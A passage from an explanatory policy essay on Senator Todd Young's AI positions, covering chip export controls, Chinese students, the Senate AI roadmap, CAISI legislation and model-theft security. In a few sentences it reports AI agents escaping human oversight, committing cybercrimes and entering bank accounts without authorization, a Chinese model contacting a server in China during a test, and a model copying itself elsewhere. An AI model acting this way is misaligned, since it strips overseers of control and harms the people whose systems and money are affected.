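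The evidence favors the controls for the next few years, but there is much less evidence about the 2030s. Young expects the contest to last a generation or longer, so he has more reason than most supporters of the controls to worry about a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs American products. Still, his stated principles put him closer to Feith than to Huang. He named leading-edge chips as an input to deny China, and he treats China as the exception to the ordinary case for trade. Those principles don't settle whether to sell China the H200. A supporter of the sales could argue that it isn't Nvidia's best chip and that selling it keeps Chinese companies dependent, while an opponent could argue that it is still far better than what they can buy at home.

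### Students from China

In a July 2024 interview, ChinaTalk host Jordan Schneider brought up Trump's idea of giving green cards to foreign PhDs and asked Young about skilled immigration. "The more the merrier!" Young said. He wanted foreign graduates of American universities to stay, hire Americans and spend their money in the country, and he thought Congress could allow this while also securing the border.

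When Schneider then asked where the United States should separate its AI work from China's, Young talked about universities. He praised Purdue, in Indiana, for changing the mix of people it trains to program AI models, and said the country should "rebalance away from Chinese nationals" toward India and other large economies that want to send more students. He called this "rewarding very good behavior".

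Schneider objected that when interviewers had asked Trump about skilled immigrants from India and Europe, Trump had added China himself. Schneider didn't want to liken Young's idea to the Chinese Exclusion Act, the 1882 law that barred Chinese laborers, but he was very uncomfortable preferring one nationality over another. Young said it made him uncomfortable too, but that this was no reason to avoid the subject. He was concerned about dual-use technology. AI that picks the best grocery list works much like AI that helps a commander make decisions in battle, so an American university could be training people who later improve the Chinese military.

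Young himself raised the brain-drain objection, that China loses talented people when they leave for the United States. He weighed this against the "leakage" of secrets through espionage, which he thought was considerable but "very difficult to quantify". He said he was "still struggling, admittedly, to reconcile" the two, and blamed the government in Beijing for creating the dilemma.

Schneider's other example was the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb with the help of many foreign scientists. He said the West won the Second World War partly because it "got the better Germans". Young asked how many foreigners had worked on the project, and suggested there were few enough to monitor. Schneider said it had employed about 130,000 people in all, but he accepted that the core group at Los Alamos was different from a broad research system. Young's reply has some merit, because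 a government can watch a few hundred scientists much more easily than every computer science department in the country. But it also supports guarding the most sensitive work, which doesn't require having fewer Chinese students overall.

Young's reasoning about chips doesn't fully apply to students. A chip that Nvidia doesn't sell to China stays out of the country unless somebody smuggles it in, but a student whom an American university turns away may end up in a Chinese laboratory. If the aim is to deny a rival critical inputs, the United States should want to recruit China's best students and persuade them to stay. The case for turning them away depends on how many go home after their training and how much the others pass on to China. Neither man gave a figure for the first, and Young thought the second was hard to measure.

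Young also narrowed his proposal as he defended it. He first wanted to shift places away from Chinese students, but later asked only whether an applicant from India should get "a little favor" over an equally qualified one from China. A tie-breaker would change far fewer admissions. It would also do little about espionage, since its purpose is to reward a more cooperative government. Young conceded that India was an imperfect example because its prime minister, Narendra Modi, had just held friendly talks with Vladimir Putin. Either version would count against a Chinese student who wanted to get away from the Communist Party, which fits badly with Young's habit of naming the party, rather than the Chinese people, as the rival.

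Young's case for research security was stronger. He said some work is so sensitive that people should face close scrutiny before joining it, and he credited the CHIPS and Science Act with raising the standard. The act bars people on federally funded projects from taking part in certain recruitment programs sponsored by China and other countries of concern. Rules like these depend on researchers' work and ties, so they can catch an American selling secrets as well as a Chinese student. They can't stop somebody from learning ordinary AI methods in an open classroom and taking them home, which was the danger in Young's grocery example. He thought far too much was still leaking, and told Schneider he was open to counterarguments.

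## How the contest shaped his positions on AI safety

Young's starting principle for domestic regulation, that Congress should mostly adapt existing law as it has for earlier technologies, has little to do with China. He made this argument in the January 2024 CSIS conversation, after Bennet called for a new federal agency to deal with the big technology companies. Young expected only a minority of problems to be "novel, entirely of a different order" and so need new law.

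The principle works well where AI does something people already do. A bank that refuses loans because of race breaks the law whether a clerk or a model makes the decision. The principle gives much less guidance on a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon, because existing laws mostly punish the person who builds the weapon and barely cover the company that trained the model. How the principle applies depends largely on which risks Young counts as new, and he did not list them.

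His view of the courts also makes the principle harder to apply. In June 2024 the Supreme Court overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which judges had deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of vague laws. Young supported the decision but admitted to ChinaTalk that it carried a risk, since agencies now have less room to interpret an old consumer law as covering a chatbot. He said it was "our time to put up or shut up", meaning that Congress would have to fill the gaps itself.

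### The forums and the Senate roadmap

Senators Young, Schumer, Rounds and Heinrich held the first AI Insight Forum in September 2023. *Young, Colleagues Host First "AI Insight Forum" with Tech Leaders* (2023), from Young's office, lists Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang among the guests, along with people from defense, research and civil society. Young later told a16z, the investment firm behind the website against California's safety bill, that keeping cameras out had helped people speak candidly. One forum covered alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. The ninth covered national security, including how to get the most military strength out of AI, according to *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Schumer's office.

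The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, usually called the Senate AI roadmap. Schumer had originally promised comprehensive legislation, but the roadmap instead gave Senate committees a long list of subjects to consider, as Young had said in January it would. It followed Young's principle of starting with existing law and also called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defense. Young told ChinaTalk that the figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Robert Work, formerly of the Pentagon. He conceded that senators needed "more clarity" about what the money would buy.

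The roadmap was much less definite about severe risks. Its introduction mentioned potential doomsday scenarios alongside lost jobs and changes in national security. It called on committees to work out when the government should require an evaluation of a model before its release, without saying that it ever should. It also called on them to consider banning social scoring by AI, citing the CCP's use of such systems as a reason. This is one of the few places where the rivalry led to a proposed limit on what Americans could do with AI.

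### Biden's order and the Republican platform

Two months later, the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal Biden's "dangerous" executive order on AI. The order, from October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. The Biden administration had also set up the AI Safety Institute at the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test advanced models. Schneider asked Young how he would persuade other Republicans that NIST's work was valuable.

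Young made light of the platform, saying such documents were sometimes written by "22-year-old interns" who got the AI portfolio because they could use ChatGPT. He was more interested in former Trump officials, some of whom he expected to return to government. He said they acknowledged that parts of Biden's order were "quite wise" and belonged in law, a view he plainly shared. He added that other parts would need revisiting, and predicted mostly continuity from one administration to the next.

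He was half right, since Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office but the institute survived. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### The Future of AI Innovation Act

CAISI exists at the executive branch's discretion. The commerce secretary can rename it and could presumably close it. Young has been trying to write it into law since 2024, with Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version of the bill by voice vote that year, according to MeriTalk, but it never became law. The senators introduced a new version in February 2026. In September, PolicyRisk still listed its status as introduced.

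The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) still gives the center a good deal of safety work, though the word "safety" has gone from the center's name. The center would help with red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and would check whether the tests that companies and academics already use work as intended. It would also study how to keep AI from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and how to protect AI systems from hackers.

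The center would help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices", and it would assess models using public information or whatever companies chose to provide. There are decent reasons to keep all of this voluntary. NIST is a measurement agency, not a regulator, and companies tend to be more open with people who can't punish them. PolicyRisk notes that the bill would exempt confidential material from public-records requests for much the same purpose. Requiring a test is also risky before anyone knows whether it measures the right thing. The drawback is that a company could withhold its most worrying model or ignore the center's advice.

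In *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), published by his office, Senator Young said he wanted AI "developed in a manner that reflects American values". The bill would form a coalition with allies to work on common standards. His office also stressed that the new version fitted Trump's AI Action Plan and what it called the "pro-innovation rebranding" of the institute.

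The voluntary approach fits poorly with Young's plan to hold Chinese firms to the allies' standards, because a voluntary standard affects a Chinese company only if a government writes it into import or purchasing rules, or if large customers insist on it.

Customers sometimes give companies a reason to follow standards that the law doesn't require. Phone makers follow common technical standards because a phone that ignores them won't connect to the network. But an AI model that ignores a safety standard may work perfectly well and cost less. The standards Young would most like to apply to China are therefore the ones most likely to need legal force, and the United States would struggle to impose them on Chinese companies while letting American companies opt out.

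### Protecting models from theft

Young's other AI security bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, has a narrower purpose. It would direct the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks, to write guidance on defending advanced AI systems. Young introduced it in 2025 with Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat who also sits on the Intelligence Committee. Capitol Releases' *Young, Kelly Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation* quotes Young warning that foreign adversaries "race to steal and exploit cutting-edge AI systems".

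To write the guidance, the NSA would have to learn what the systems can do. The bill text from Senator Young's office directs the agency to review companies' published plans for managing dangerous capabilities, interview experts, hold roundtables and visit AI developers' facilities.

Protecting a model from outsiders is different from making it behave safely. The valuable part of a model is its weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Good security keeps spies from copying the weights, but it doesn't stop a paying customer from using the model to plan an attack, or the model from doing something its developer never wanted.

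Preventing the theft of AI models and making them safe are overlapping problems. A thief can retrain a stolen model to remove its safeguards, so preventing theft also protects those safeguards. Strong controls on copying would also make it harder for a misbehaving model to copy itself to another computer. But a company could follow all of the NSA's guidance and still release a dangerous product.

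Theft is also the part of AI safety that fits Young's framing most easily, because it involves a foreign adversary from which American companies want protection. A model that misbehaves inside an American laboratory is much harder to present as part of a competition with the CCP.

### The letter to Rubio

By September 2026 that kind of failure had become a political issue. On September 16, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders about several whistleblower accounts and a summer of incidents involving AI agents. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the signatories, models had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. The coalition wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits.

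Young wrote to Marco Rubio eight days later and asked for much less. Young's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, addressed Rubio as national security adviser, a post he holds along with secretary of state. Young wanted the National Security Council to hold "recurring discussions" with leading AI developers and cybersecurity experts.

The administration had already set up one such channel in July, a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services could share the software flaws they found, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Regular talks with the National Security Council would reach the officials who advise the president on threats, and could cover dangers that software patches can't fix. It is unclear whether Rubio took up the idea.

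In November, Cantwell and Rounds made a similar request to another part of the administration, the Super Intelligence Task Force. In a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published, they asked it to bring together AI developers, cybersecurity companies and the operators of critical infrastructure. They gave four reasons for urgency: old flaws that AI had found in software used by millions of websites, unauthorized AI agents in bank accounts, a wave of data breaches in Japan, and a Chinese model that had tried to contact a server in China during a test. They said the last finding didn't establish deliberate malice. Only that finding concerned a Chinese model, and most of the problem would remain if China stopped competing.

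### Binding rules and state laws

Young has left room for binding rules on frontier AI, the most capable current models, but has not proposed any. His 2024 principle allows new laws for new risks, and the roadmap he signed raised the possibility of mandatory testing. His own bills rely on voluntary standards, government guidance and research.

His view on state laws is less clear. Republicans close to the industry wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, arguing partly that dozens of different rulebooks would slow the country down against China. Senator Ted Cruz and the White House were among those behind the effort (WYSU, 2026). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip the moratorium from a budget bill. Thom Tillis cast the only vote to keep it, so Young voted to remove it. But Cruz, who had written the moratorium, also voted to remove it after losing the argument,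 so Young's vote is weak evidence that he opposed it. He could still support a federal law that replaces state rules with national ones, an outcome the September coalition feared if the national rules were weak.

### Does the rivalry help or hurt AI safety?

The rivalry with China may have given Young and other Republicans a reason to support safety work they would otherwise distrust. They could defend CAISI as a way to keep America's lead while their party campaigned against Biden's AI policies. Other Republicans do argue this way. In May 2026, Jim Banks urged the administration to address the security risks of advanced AI and "intensifying AI competition with China" in the same letter (Senator Banks's office, *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*, 2026). A month later, Ted Budd of North Carolina defended CAISI's evaluations as part of American competitiveness, in response to an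 executive order that had given classified testing of models' hacking abilities to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

Young may not have needed the China argument. When Schneider invited him to make the case for NIST to fellow Republicans, he talked about responsible regulation and continuity and didn't mention China. Republican voters may not need the argument either. WYSU cites polling by Vanderbilt University in which more Republicans than Democrats favored regulating AI. The argument probably matters more to Republican officials, who have to reconcile support for a testing agency with their party's dislike of regulation.

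Critics think the same framing does more harm than good. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once the Trump administration treats American primacy in technology as a matter of national security, it can oppose any slowing of AI development as strategically dangerous. The article criticizes the administration, and Young has been friendlier to oversight than much of it, but some of his statements suggest similar reasoning.

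The clearest example is personal data, where competition with China conflicts with the privacy standards Young wants to export. He told ChinaTalk that countries such as China and Russia can take the health and genetic data of their whole populations "without having any moral qualms or legal obstacles". He concluded that the United States would have to "up our game" and unlock more data for training, though he also wanted clear property rights so that developers would know what they could use.

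The rivalry also affects which models he wants the government to examine. In August 2025 Young and six other Republican senators asked Lutnick to look into DeepSeek and other Chinese open models. They also wanted a briefing for Congress on the findings and any threats (Budd, Cassidy and colleagues, 2025). The request was reasonable because American companies were using these models. But government testers can download open Chinese models without permission, while under Young's bill they would see an unreleased American model only if its developer agreed. Under a voluntary system, the government could end up examining China's models more closely than America's most advanced ones.

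The charge that Young's focus on competition leads him to neglect AI's harms at home is weaker. In March 2026 he joined Mark Warner, Josh Hawley and other senators in asking for better federal data on how AI affects jobs, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. They wanted questions about AI added to the survey behind the monthly jobs report. The request was modest, but it was unrelated to competition with China.

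It is unclear whether the rivalry with China keeps binding rules out of Young's bills. Many Republicans would prefer voluntary standards even if China had no AI industry, and a bill with compulsory testing would have had a harder time getting through committee by voice vote. Wanting to compete with China also doesn't necessarily lead to opposing rules. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, Democrats linked America's competitive lead to clear rules for frontier models.

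Cooperation with Beijing is the hardest test of Young's positions on AI safety. In September 2026, Cantwell and 16 other senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi Jinping on how both countries develop, test and use frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Axios reported that after a summit that month, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, but he gave no details.

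Young's remarks in May, before Trump's earlier visit to China, give some indication of how he might judge such talks. He was open to negotiating, but he didn't list AI safety among his priorities. The international work in his AI bill is with allies. His position doesn't rule out a safety agreement with Beijing, and both countries have a reason to want one if their models can break into a hospital's computers.

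Young often uses the Cold War as his model, but when he listed its lessons for CSIS, he left out the hotline between Washington and Moscow and the treaties limiting nuclear weapons. These are precedents for agreements between rivals, because the two governments negotiated them while each was still trying to win.
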